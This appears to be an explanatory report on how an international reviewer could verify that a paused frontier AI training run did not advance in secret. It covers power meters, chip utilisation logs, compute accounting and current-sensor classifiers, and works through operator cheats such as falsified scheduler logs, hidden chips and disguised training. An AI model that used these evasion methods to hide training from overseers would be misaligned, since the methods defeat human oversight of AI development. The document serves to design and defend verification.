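# Verifying that a frontier training run stayed paused and resumed from the approved checkpoint

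## What must a reviewer confirm when a training run is put on hold?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. A company produces one through a single long computation, the training run, which can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Some proposals for governing AI training would add hold points, which are stages at which the run must stop until an outside body has examined the partly trained model and allowed the run to continue. In this report, the operator is the company or state that runs the cluster of chips, and the reviewer is the outside body, assumed to be an international one that accepts none of the operator's claims without checking them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, uses the terms Prover and Verifier for the two parties, as does much of the technical literature. No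 known treaty in force contains a hold point, so the checks a reviewer would need exist mostly as proposals, simulations and small experiments.

### How a run advances

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of numbers that usually start out random. Training repeats one step many times. The cluster draws a batch of examples from the training data, computes the model's output on them, and scores how wrong the output was. It then works out which small change to each weight would have lowered the error (the gradient), and an algorithm called the optimiser makes a corresponding change to the weights, called a weight update. Later stages of training, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or rewarding the model for solving tasks, use a different signal but also end each step with a weight update.

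The weights alone do not settle what the next step will be. Common optimisers keep two running averages for each weight, the order of the data matters, and some operations draw random numbers. The full training state after step $t$ is therefore

$$S_t = (w_t, o_t, r_t, d_t),$$

where $w$ is the weights, $o$ the optimiser's values, $r$ the state of the random number generators and $d$ the position in the data. Each step computes $S_{t+1} = F(S_t)$, with $F$ standing for the code, the settings and the dataset.

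A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. Some checkpoints hold only $w_t$, which is enough to run and test the model. To continue the run exactly as if it had not been paused, the operator needs all of $S_t$. An operator with only the weights can still train further with a fresh optimiser, but the training will follow a somewhat different path. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, the weights take up 2 terabytes. A common arrangement also stores a more precise copy of each weight and the two optimiser values, at four bytes apiece, which brings the total to 14 terabytes, small enough to fit on one large server drive.

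A busy cluster during a hold is hard for a reviewer to interpret because it may be legitimately running inference, which means running a model to get outputs. Inference uses the same kind of chip as training and performs the first part of a training step, but stops before the weights change. Harack and colleagues expect the share of computing used for inference to keep growing, since newer "reasoning" models use far more computation on each answer.

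### What "paused" means

A run that stops at step $T$ is paused if nobody updates the weights of the run or any copy of it, on any machine, until the hold is lifted. Copies include earlier checkpoints of the same run. Otherwise an operator could restart from a checkpoint saved the day before, pass step $T$ within a day or so, and truthfully say that the file from step $T$ had never changed.

Much work can continue under this definition. The evaluation itself is inference on the held model, possibly a lot of it. The operator can keep serving older models to customers, replace broken chips and run diagnostic jobs. Testers sometimes also want to fine-tune a model briefly, because this can reveal abilities that ordinary questions miss. Strictly, fine-tuning updates the weights of a copy, so an agreement would have to list it as an exception and specify what happens to the fine-tuned weights afterwards.

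The definition above permits small experiments during the hold, which are harder to classify. Researchers could train small models to compare data mixtures or optimiser settings, then use the results to update $F$. The held weights would not change, but the run would restart with a better recipe. The definition also permits an older model, or the held model itself, to generate training data for the run to use after the hold, which raises the same problem. It even permits training a new model on the held model's outputs, which passes on some of the held model's abilities without copying its weights.

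Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that allowing research to continue while a training run is on hold defeats much of the purpose of the hold. Better methods accumulate unused, which Lifland calls a "software overhang". They can leak or be stolen during the hold, and progress may come in a burst once the reviewer approves the run. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that goes into AI research. Companies would report how much of their compute goes to AI research, to safety research and to serving customers, and outside auditors would check the reports. Lifland reports medium confidence in the argument as a whole.

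Even a verified hold is worth less if training methods improve while the run is paused, and how much less depends on how the agreement spaces its hold points. If the next hold point comes after a fixed amount of further computation, and methods improve by a fifth during the hold, the model will advance about a fifth further than the reviewer planned before the next review. Shortening the next interval would partly correct for this, and a cap on research compute would do more. To verify a cap, however, the reviewer would have to detect small experiments, which are much easier to hide than the continuation of a frontier run.

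### Four separate claims

Before relying on a hold, the reviewer needs grounds for believing four things:

1. The declared cluster did not advance the run during the hold.
2. No copy of the run advanced anywhere else.
3. The model that the reviewer evaluated was the committed checkpoint, meaning the one the operator fixed at the stop by publishing a value that binds it to that exact file.
4. Training resumed from that checkpoint.

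Confirming one of these claims does not confirm the others. In a hypothetical case, an operator halts a run at step 400,000 and commits to the checkpoint. The reviewer tests the model for thirty days, finds nothing alarming and allows the run to resume. Each of the following four ways for the operator to cheat would make exactly one of the claims false.

- **The cluster keeps training at night.** By the end of the hold it has reached step 410,000. The operator puts those weights aside for its own researchers and restarts publicly from step 400,000. No other site took part, the tests ran on the right model, and the restart was honest.
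- **The cluster does no training, but a drive leaves the building.** Someone loads the training state onto rented machines in another country and carries on there, more slowly. Every record from the declared cluster is accurate.
- **Nobody updates any weights.** The server that answers the reviewer's test questions, however, is running the checkpoint from step 300,000, which the operator saved weeks earlier and which is worse at the dangerous tasks under test. Training then resumes from step 400,000, with a model that no outsider has tested.
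- **Everything is honest until release.** The operator then loads a side branch, which split from the main run at step 350,000 and trained on additional biology data before the hold began. The branch did not move during the hold, so the pause was real and the evaluation was sound, but it was an evaluation of some other weights.

The cheats also leave traces in different places. Electricity records might reveal the night-time training but not the swapped test server. A file fingerprint could identify the side branch, but it cannot show that a second copy of the approved file is in use abroad.

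### Why the two claims about not training are harder

The operator can produce evidence that the tested model was the committed one and that training resumed from it, because these claims concern particular files and events. It is harder to prove that the cluster did not train and that no copy trained elsewhere, because these are claims that something did not happen. Harack and colleagues give the example of a state that can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but may need to hand over a lot of evidence of several kinds to convince others that it lacks one.

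They list three methods of verification. Inspectors start from declarations, since a declared site or process gives them something definite to check. At the same time, they look for omissions and inconsistencies in the other side's declarations. They also use the fact that a key input such as computing power is finite, so the more of it the operator can account for, the less remains for hidden work.

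That last method is demanding. Suppose a country has a million known AI chips, the paused run was using 100,000 of them, and the reviewer accounts for 97% of the million over a thirty-day hold. The remaining 30,000 chips could have supplied 900,000 chip-days of work, or nine days of progress at the original pace. To get the bound below one day, the reviewer would have to account for roughly 99.7% of the chips. This calculation is pessimistic because it treats scattered chips as being as efficient as a single cluster, but Harack and colleagues deliberately plan around nearly the same assumption, that training across many data centres will work with minimal losses. They also point out that the method fails if a state makes chips in secret, because the total wouldn't include them.

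The declared cluster is easier to check because the reviewer knows where the chips are and can count them. The reviewer must still establish what the chips were doing while permitted work continued around the clock. The claim about copies extends beyond this cluster to every machine the operator might own, rent or borrow.

Published assessments differ on how close such checks are to working. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable if implemented today and verifiable after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, is more optimistic. It lists the amount of compute, and its division between training and inference, among the properties that can be verified now or soon. Much of the gap probably comes from different assumptions about cooperation. The Board's methods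 include human audits that need "some access and trust", and it adds that between geopolitical rivals the hardware would first need better protection against tampering. For verification built into the hardware for use between states, it found expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. A suspicious international reviewer checking a hold is in a similar position to a geopolitical rival, so the more cautious rating is the better guide here.

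### Where policy stands in December 2026

Interest in slowing AI development has grown quickly this year. Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self improvement*, report that more than 1,300 employees of US frontier companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The most detailed plan from the head of a leading company comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, but it is not a plan for pauses. He wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026), and in November he called a general stop both infeasible and undesirable (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

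Still, two of the November proposals resemble a hold. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal frontier training, as well as commercial releases, where the risk to the public is unacceptable. If the government blocked a run already under way, a reviewer would need to check all four claims in the list. The other proposal is a waiting period before a much more capable new model can help to improve later ones. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, says the proposed law would set this period at 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. Because the wait restricts what a company does with a finished model, a reviewer would look for forbidden inference rather than the forbidden weight updates that would break a hold.

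*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company chose the delay and announced it. The delay comes before the run starts, so there is no intermediate checkpoint to approve. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which gives some idea of what an operator could gain by cheating during a hold of similar length.

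There is less verification between governments. Amodei's September plan lists coordination with authoritarian governments as its third step and names verifying compliance as a challenge. In the November essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps towards an incident reporting hotline with China. A hotline carries only what each side decides to report and doesn't let either side inspect the other's clusters.

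The newest commitments are domestic. In early December the White House published deadlines agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, the six signatories of a September accord on AI. Each company is to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor with good access might one day check a hold inside one of these companies, but the company hires the auditor, and the arrangement gives a foreign government no way to test the result.

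None of these measures yet provides an international check of a paused run. A treaty that sets out terms for inspectors exists only as a draft. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a more modest scheme, which it considers technically feasible. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the firms that supply the computing power would confirm the notice before granting access. A reviewer would learn from this that a run was about to begin, but could not use it to confirm that the run had later stopped.

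## Can power and utilisation records show that a cluster is idle?

The simplest hold stops all work on the cluster, including permitted work such as serving customers. The operator either switches the machines off or leaves them on but idle. The reviewer then only has to confirm that the chips are computing nothing, which is easier than recognising training among other jobs. Electricity use is the obvious evidence, because every arithmetic operation consumes power.

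### What a meter would record

Power arrives from the grid, passes through transformers and backup batteries, and branches out to halls, racks, servers and chips. A reviewer could put a meter at any of these points. A meter at the grid connection measures grid power for the whole site without anyone entering the computer halls, but it misses power generated on site. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) lists backup generators among a data centre's typical equipment, so the reviewer would have to meter those as well.

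An idle AI chip draws far less power than a busy one. Vercellino and colleagues measured the power draw of Nvidia H100s, a common type of AI chip (a graphics processing unit, or GPU), ten times a second. An idle H100 drew 72.5 watts on average, and one under full load drew about 695 watts.

The rest of the site draws roughly as much power as the chips themselves. A server with eight H100s also contains ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans. Its manufacturer rates it at 10.2 kW, although an earlier test that Vercellino and colleagues cite found a peak of 8.4 kW in training. Network switches, power conversion and cooling outside the servers also draw power. Vercellino and colleagues say that computing equipment accounts for as much as 90% of a site's load. At that share and the server's rated power, the site uses about 1.4 kW for each busy chip.

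However, "idle" covers more than one state. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) recorded the power and activity of 756 GPUs in a university cluster every second for 31 days. In one example, an L40S, a smaller Nvidia chip, drew about 35 watts with no program loaded and about 110 watts with a program loaded but doing almost nothing. In a controlled test, the extra draw did not fade during a pause of 2,048 seconds (about 34 minutes). All six chip models in the cluster behaved this way, including the much newer B200.

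For 100,000 chips like the L40S, the difference would be 7.5 MW without any computation. An operator could therefore attribute much suspicious power use to programs that were merely loaded. An agreement on an idle hold should probably require the operator to unload every program, to rule out this explanation.

### How much training fits inside the error

A hypothetical cluster has 100,000 chips and draws 140 MW at full load, or 1.4 kW per chip including its share of the cluster's other power use. If the reviewer's estimate of the power used for computing could be wrong by 1% of full load, 1.4 MW might go unnoticed, which is enough to run about 1,000 chips. Over a 60-day hold, those chips would do 60,000 chip-days of work, as much as the full cluster does in 0.6 days.

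In general, the hidden progress, in days of the full cluster's work, is the error (as a share of full load) multiplied by the length of the hold:

| Error, as a share of full load | 14-day hold | 60-day hold | 90-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 days | 0.06 days | 0.09 days |
| 1% | 0.14 days | 0.6 days | 0.9 days |
| 5% | 0.7 days | 3 days | 4.5 days |

These figures are too low for a cluster that stays on. An idle chip already draws power, so using it for training adds only the difference between its idle and working power. For an H100, that is about 620 watts at the chip and perhaps 700 watts with cooling and conversion losses, if the rest of the server draws no more than before. On that assumption, 1.4 MW could cover 2,000 chips rather than 1,000, and the 0.6 days become 1.2. However, the calculation also assumes that the hidden chips train as efficiently as the original cluster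 did, which tends to overstate how much training the operator could hide.

The main source of error is probably the reviewer's estimate of what the site would draw if the operator were honest, rather than the meter. That draw changes with the weather, the cooling settings and the number of machines under repair. If the idle site should draw 15 MW and the reviewer can predict this only to within 10%, the uncertainty is 1.5 MW, slightly more than 1% of full load, even with a perfect meter.

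Meters on each rack would help a lot, because at the grid connection the load from 1,000 busy chips might be mistaken for extra cooling on a warm afternoon. In a rack of eight servers with eight H100s each, the 64 idle chips draw about 4.6 kW, plus whatever the processors and fans use, and one busy chip adds at least 0.6 kW. If an operator spread 1,000 busy chips across 1,000 racks, one per rack, the draw of each rack would still rise noticeably, and the chips would have to exchange their results across the whole building.

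### An upper bound on hidden computation

So far the example has assumed that a given amount of energy pays for a given amount of computation. An operator who wants to cheat can change that exchange rate. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much work such an operator could hide from a reviewer whose power meter is perfectly accurate. They start from a simple model of a chip's power at any moment:

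$$P = rF + P_0$$

Here $F$ is the number of operations per second, $r$ is the energy each operation uses, and $P_0$ is the overhead power the chip draws when it is not computing. The meter measures only the total power, $P$.

The energy per operation, $r$, depends on the number format, the data values, where the data sits in memory, and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. On an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, Kimpson and colleagues measured values from 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation for 8-bit integers that were all zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit numbers chosen to flip as many bits as possible. The same amount of energy could therefore support about 25 times as much computation in the first case as in the second.

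The reviewer raises an alarm only if the total energy exceeds the most that an honest operator could have used. To stay under that limit, a cheating operator runs the declared work as cheaply as possible, keeps the overhead low, and spends the savings on hidden work. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Together these limits give the bound:

$$\beta(h) = \min\left[\,h\,\frac{r_{\text{hi}}-r_{\text{lo}}}{r_{\text{cov}}} + \frac{\Delta P_0}{r_{\text{cov}}\,F_{\max}},\;\; (1-h)\,\gamma\,\right]$$

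- $\beta$ is the most hidden work that the meter reading allows, as a share of what the chip could do in the same period at its peak rate for the declared number format.
- $h$ is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work takes up.
- $r_{\text{hi}}$ and $r_{\text{lo}}$ are the highest and lowest plausible energy costs of a declared operation, and $r_{\text{cov}}$ is the lowest cost of a hidden one.
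- $\Delta P_0$ is the width of the range in which the overhead could lie.
- $F_{\max}$ is the peak rate for the declared format, and $\gamma$ is how many times faster the chip runs the hidden work's format.

In an idle hold there is no declared work, so $h = 0$ and the first term disappears, leaving only the uncertainty about idle power. Kimpson and colleagues measured idle power from 62.9 watts, on a card with nothing loaded, to 96.2 watts, on a card that had just finished a heavy job. After allowing 5% for sensor error, they get $\Delta P_0 = 41.2$ watts. The A100's peak rate is 312 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers, and the lowest-energy hidden operation they consider uses 0.51 picojoules. The formula then gives $\beta \approx 0.26$, which amounts to more than 15 days of the chip's peak output over a 60-day hold.

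That result is much too pessimistic for training, because it assumes that hidden operations use as little energy as multiplying zeros by zeros. When Kimpson and colleagues ran a layer of a real language model on real text, each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules. With that figure, the bound falls to about 0.05, or three days in sixty. They caution that they tested only two arrangements of one model layer, and that their result is not a minimum for all useful work.

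The idle range is also too wide for a long hold. The 96.2-watt reading came from a card that was still settling, whose power fell to 76.5 watts over five consecutive readings. A card would stay in that condition for two months only if someone kept giving it work. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that if the reviewer could measure the overhead directly, only about 8.5 watts of sensor error would remain. Using the real-text energy figure, that error would equal roughly 0.01 of a chip, or 0.6 days in a 60-day hold. Real training runs below a chip's peak rate, so each of these figures would represent somewhat more time on the original run.

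The bound is much looser when the cluster also has permitted work to do. If the verifier has checked the declared number format and knows nothing else, the worst case is $\beta = 1.16$, which occurs when declared work fills 42% of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed one because hidden 8-bit work runs twice as fast as the declared 16-bit work. This worst case assumes that the operator can set every quantity to its most favourable value at once, which may not be possible. But Kimpson and colleagues also built a working cheat that hid 0.41 of a chip's capacity while doing the same declared work as an honest run and passing the energy test.

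A reviewer can tighten the bound by re-running the declared work on trusted hardware, with the same data, and measuring the energy it uses. The operator can then no longer do cheap work and pass it off as expensive work. In the formula, the gap $r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}}$ shrinks from 1.09 picojoules to whatever difference remains between the reviewer's hardware and the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assume 0.05 picojoules for this. The effect of that step, and of two further assumptions, is large:

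| What the reviewer knows or assumes (cumulative) | Worst-case hidden work, as a share of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| Power reading and declared number format | 1.16 |
| Declared work re-run, with the chip's clock speed known | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs as much as the tested model layer | 0.071 |
| The chip has had a program loaded throughout | 0.059 |

Every row below the first depends on the clock speed, which rises and falls with the voltage. If the operator can choose the speed unobserved, the energy used may differ by a factor of about 1.5, and re-running the work leaves the bound near 1. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of pinning down the clock speed can be deployed today. They suggest that an antenna beside the rack might one day detect it.

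All the paper's measurements come from a single chip model and use its built-in energy counter rather than an external meter. The paper gives no version of the formula for a whole facility, where the operator could also choose how to spread work across chips. For now, the bound is most useful as a guide to which uncertainties matter. In an idle hold, the important uncertainty is about idle power, and re-running work can't reduce it because there is no declared work to re-run.

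### Utilisation records and how to falsify them

A power meter cannot show which job used the energy, so the reviewer also needs the operator's records. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, normally logs who submitted each job, which chips it got and when it started and stopped. The reviewer can add up those entries to account for the cluster's use in chip-hours. The chips normally also have counters that measure how busy their arithmetic units are, how much data is moving, their clock speed and their power draw.

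Lei and colleagues matched each second of counter data from each chip to a job, using timestamps and the scheduler's list of assigned chips. The data took up 20 to 100 megabytes per server per day. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips in eight-chip servers would produce at most 75 terabytes over a 60-day hold, so storage is no obstacle.

To check the records against the meter, a reviewer would use the logs to work out how long each chip was off, empty, loaded or busy. They would multiply those times by the power that type of chip draws in each state, then add the energy used by other equipment to get the total the site should have used. If the meter shows more, something on the site was drawing power that is missing from the records.

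Reviewers have to check the records chip by chip, because average utilisation is a poor guide to energy use. In one experiment, Lei and colleagues moved the work of eight lightly loaded chips onto fewer of them and left the rest nearly idle. Average utilisation hardly changed, but energy use fell by 44%.

This reconciliation depends on honest records, but the operator runs the scheduler and controls the software that reads the counters. An administrator could delete a job from the log, record it as a repair, or alter the driver so that busy chips report zero activity. Kimpson and colleagues point out that tamper-resistant ways of reading a chip's counters do not yet exist. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests audit trails that are hard to falsify, possibly using cryptography. These would stop an operator from changing past log entries, but not from making a false entry to begin with.

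An operator who hides a job from the logs must still account for the energy recorded by the external meter, for instance by exaggerating the cooling load or claiming that programs were loaded but inactive. Finer metering rules out more of these explanations. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) meters individual GPUs, using an external coil on the supply current, and includes idle among the states an operator can declare.

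A reviewer could also run test tasks on a supposedly idle chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) presents tasks that take longer when the chip is already busy, so the reviewer does not need to trust the counters. One of them checks whether data is in the chip's own memory. The operator could respond by suspending the hidden job whenever a test arrives. Frequent unannounced tests that fill the memory would make this burdensome, since the operator would have to move the hidden job's data out and back each time. Kimpson and colleagues object that such tests still run on hardware the operator controls.

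### Accounting for every chip-hour

Records showing that individual chips were idle do not show that the whole cluster was idle if some chips are missing from them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a broader method called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what every chip did, the reviewer checks that the register is correct, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. During an idle hold, the register should show almost no work, and any chip-hours of real work need an explanation.

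Dean and Larsen (2026) give the most concrete recent design in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They propose that AI companies log every workload with its chip-hours, chip type and time window, along with details such as the user, model and data. Each company would sort its workloads into categories and publish the totals, for example every two weeks, and a third-party auditor would verify them. The design is meant to limit the share of computing that goes into making AI more capable, rather than to enforce a pause.

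Dean and Larsen define idle compute as compute that is switched off or not in use. This includes spare machines kept running in case others fail, downtime, and new racks not yet in service. The company estimates the total, which is 7% of its compute in their example. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, that would be 7,000 chips, which could do 4.2 days of the full cluster's work during a 60-day hold. A category this large needs as much checking as any other, because an operator that wanted to avoid questions about some chips would most naturally label them idle.

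Dean and Larsen consider their basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional audit measures could hold the error to about 6%. Nobody has yet tried the scheme, and in their post introducing it, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail. If 6% of the example cluster escaped the audit for a whole 60-day hold, the run could advance by 3.6 days.

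An idle hold might do better than 6%, since auditors would not have to judge which research projects make models more capable. But Dean and Larsen designed their scheme for companies, and warn that executives might deceive the public even if false reports carried real legal liability. A state that controls both the operator and the auditor would be a harder case. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* goes further, arguing that checking only totals, such as the split between training and inference, is not enough to rule out covert development.

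### Switched off or idle?

Switching the cluster off avoids most of these problems. With the breakers open, the racks should draw nothing, so the reviewer doesn't have to estimate idle power or trust any log. Hiding 1.4 MW of computing is much harder at a site that should be drawing a few hundred kilowatts for lights, security and storage than at one that should be drawing 15 MW. Meters on the grid connection and the generators might be enough. Lifland similarly argues that nearly all proposals for slowing AI that are "less extreme than shutting off the GPUs" need audited accounts of computing.

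A switched-off cluster draws no power, but neither does an empty rack, so an operator could move the chips elsewhere and continue the run there while the meters still read zero. A reviewer can test chips that are idle but powered on, which gives some evidence that they are still in place. For a switched-off cluster, the reviewer would need inspections, seals or cameras. Scher and Thiergart think this kind of physical access can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready.

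| | Switched off | Left idle |
|---|---|---|
| Expected draw of 100,000 H100s | Close to zero | About 7 MW for the chips alone |
| What a meter outside the halls can support | No substantial computing on site, if it covers every supply | A rough limit on computing, since idle draw varies |
| What the reviewer needs inside | Proof that the chips are still there | Rack meters, and checks that no programs are loaded |
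| Main cost to the operator | No service, and a slower restart | No service, and a power bill for idle machines |

Switching everything off would also leave the reviewer without chips to test the held model, unless the tests took place elsewhere. A practical arrangement would keep a few racks running on their own metered supply and switch off the rest. If the evaluation needed 1,000 chips, the operator could misuse at most those 1,000, which again limits hidden progress to 0.6 days over a 60-day hold. The reviewer could then concentrate on what those racks were computing.

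## Can sensors tell training from the work that is still allowed?

An operator will accept a hold more readily if its chips can keep serving customers. But the cluster is then busy around the clock, so high power use is no longer suspicious, and Kimpson and colleagues' bound on the amount of hidden computation is at its loosest. The reviewer therefore needs evidence of what kind of work the chips are doing. Four studies published since June 2026 test whether sensors can provide it. Three measured real chips, and one simulated a whole data centre.

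### The rhythm of training

The phases of a training step draw different amounts of current. Computing the gradient (the backward pass) takes about twice as much arithmetic as computing the model's output (the forward pass). Chips that share a run then exchange their gradients so that they all make the same change to the weights. The optimiser then updates the weights, which takes little arithmetic but a lot of reading from and writing to memory, so the current dips briefly. This pattern repeats with each step.

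In a large run the chips work in lockstep, because none can begin the next step until all have exchanged gradients. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports from production data that a chip runs near its maximum power while computing and can fall almost to its idle level during the exchange. Most of the recorded fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. *EasyRider* (2026) puts the drop at 80–95% of a large cluster's load, within a fraction of a second. Swings of that size can endanger grid equipment, so operators have their own reasons to smooth them out.

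Inference has no backward pass or weight update. The model first reads the whole prompt at once (prefill), which takes a lot of arithmetic and power. It then produces the answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. This phase, called decode, draws less power because the chip spends much of it waiting for data from memory. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes chips shifting rapidly between prefill, decode and idle as traffic changes. Requests also start and finish at different times, so the power draw of a busy inference cluster should fluctuate irregularly.

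Average activity is a much weaker clue than how activity changes over time. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, but a sensor does not record how many tokens the chip processes. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an Nvidia H100. In 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range for training. They concluded that a detector has to use changes over time.

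### Two designs

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, by Kimpson, compares two detector designs that Scher and Thiergart proposed. The first is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples. The reviewer runs permitted and forbidden work on its own chips, including any disguises it can think of, trains the classifier on the recordings, and applies it to the operator's chips. The second is a declared-work check. The reviewer gets temporary access to the operator's chips and records only the permitted work, and the check then flags anything that differs from those recordings.

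| | Classifier | Declared-work check |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from | Examples of training, inference and other work | Recordings of the declared work only |
| An alarm means | The chip seems to be training | The chip is doing something undeclared |
| Hidden training escapes if it resembles | Anything except training | The declared work |
| Main weakness | Disguises and workloads missing from the examples | Incomplete or corrupted recordings |

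*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a 2026 workshop paper, tests a third arrangement, in which the detector learns only from examples of training. After learning from one family of language models, the detector recognised training runs of another family and classed inference as well outside the pattern. This might help an operator prove that it is training when it says it is. During a hold, however, the operator's motive would be to hide training, and disguised training would only have to fall outside the pattern to avoid detection.

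The declared-work check suits a hold well in principle, because an agreement can require the operator to declare everything it runs. The reviewer can then investigate any undeclared work without first proving that it was training.

### Classifiers and disguised training

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a coil around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 to detect changes in the current. In a real inspection, the coil would belong to the reviewer, so the operator's software could not alter its readings. They recorded 930 five-second traces at about ten million samples a second. The traces covered 17 open-weight language models, each doing inference and three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI workloads such as sorting, copying memory or sitting idle.

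They reduced each trace to 30 numbers, most of which describe how strongly the current fluctuates at different frequencies. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, first separated AI work from everything else and then separated training from inference. It was right 97% of the time on models whose traces were not in its training data, whereas always guessing the most common class would have been right 55% of the time. Accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 samples a second, so a reviewer might be able to use much cheaper recording equipment.

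Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded 680 traces of training in four categories of disguise. They tested two forests on each category, one fitted without any disguised training and one fitted with the other three categories. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals across the 17 models.

| Category of disguise | Detected with no disguises in the examples | Detected after learning the other three categories |
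|---|---|---|
| Chunked optimiser update | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% |
| Dilution | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Diluted low-rank adaptation | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| Diluted low-rank adaptation, with an extra rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

Low-rank adaptation trains a small add-on to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged, so each update is brief. The extra rule, which looks for the dip in current during that update, greatly improved detection. But Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule for this particular disguise, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the detector would catch other disguises.

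This weakness matters less for continuing a frontier run than for specialising a finished model, because an add-on limits what the model can learn. The disguises also cut training speed by 28–69% compared with ordinary training of the full model. In the earlier example of 1,000 hidden chips in a cluster of 100,000, that would reduce progress over a 60-day hold from 0.6 days to between 0.2 and 0.4 days.

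Rahman and Tajdari read nine of the chips' own counters once a second. Their dataset covers 1,404 runs on nine GPU types, from a laptop chip to the B200, with up to eight chips working together. Their random forest classifier was 98.2% accurate overall, but it wrongly flagged about 3% of the non-training windows as training. At that rate, checking every half-minute of every chip in a large cluster would swamp inspectors with false alarms.

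The forest worked well on a new chip type when it had been trained on a variety of others. When trained on eight types, it classified undisguised work on the ninth with at least 99.4% accuracy. A forest trained on a single consumer chip often got less than half of the data-centre cases right. Reviewers would therefore want to train it on a wide range of chips, though not necessarily on the operator's exact chip model.

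Rahman and Tajdari also ran five rounds in which they invented new disguises and then refitted the classifier. The first classifier, which had learned only from ordinary work, missed nearly all the training in several categories. After refitting, it detected every disguise it had examples of. Excluding the last round, detection averaged 95.2% for categories it had no examples of. In the last round, the simulated operator had a copy of the previous classifier, and some of its hidden training escaped that classifier up to 94% of the time. Refitting on the other disguises from that round brought detection of the unfamiliar ones to 43–87%. A reviewer would have to keep its classifier secret and keep updating it, which is awkward for an international body whose members will want to inspect the method.

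As with utilisation records, the larger problem is that the operator could falsify the counters. Rahman and Tajdari assume this cannot happen, but they say chips would need a protected way to read the counters, signed transmission to the reviewer and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. An external power meter can partly substitute for these protections. Rahman and Tajdari compared the counters on a desktop machine with readings from a metered wall plug. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the machine drew 68–80 watts more than the GPU's counters showed. With several disguises, it drew 180–230 watts more, because they kept the machine's main processor busy.

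### A check that learns only the declared work

Kimpson tested the declared-work check with the same kind of coil, again on one H200. The recordings total 23.4 hours over several days. All the AI work used one small language model with 168 million parameters (weights). The declared work was decode, prefill and idle time. The hidden work was training in five categories of disguise, including taking turns with the declared inference (time-sharing) and running beside it (co-location).

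The check cuts the recording into five-second windows and describes each one with 25 numbers. An isolation forest then gives the window a score $s(x)$. This algorithm splits the data at random, over and over, and counts how many splits it takes to separate a window from the rest. Unusual windows come apart quickly and get high scores. The check flags a window when

$$s(x) > \tau, \qquad \tau = Q_{0.95}\{\,s(y) : y \in C\,\},$$

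where $C$ is a separate set of recordings of declared work and $Q_{0.95}$ is the score that 95% of its windows do not exceed. The reference therefore has two parts: the recordings that teach the forest what is normal, and the recordings in $C$ that set the threshold. To avoid reacting to a single odd window, the monitor raises an alarm only when it has flagged three of the last five, with a new window starting every second.

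With a complete reference, the check flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows in every category of disguise, although it had learned from none of them. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor on a day of recordings that contained 188 complete episodes of time-shared training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. It detected all 188, but in 47 of them the alarm was already on when the training began. In the other 141, the median delay from the first training step to the alarm was 3.0 seconds.

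The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It raised no alarms in the remaining half-hour or so of decode. A test that short is compatible with a true rate as high as six false alarms an hour. The margin was also thin, as the lowest-scoring window of the best-hidden run scored 0.658 against a threshold of 0.629.

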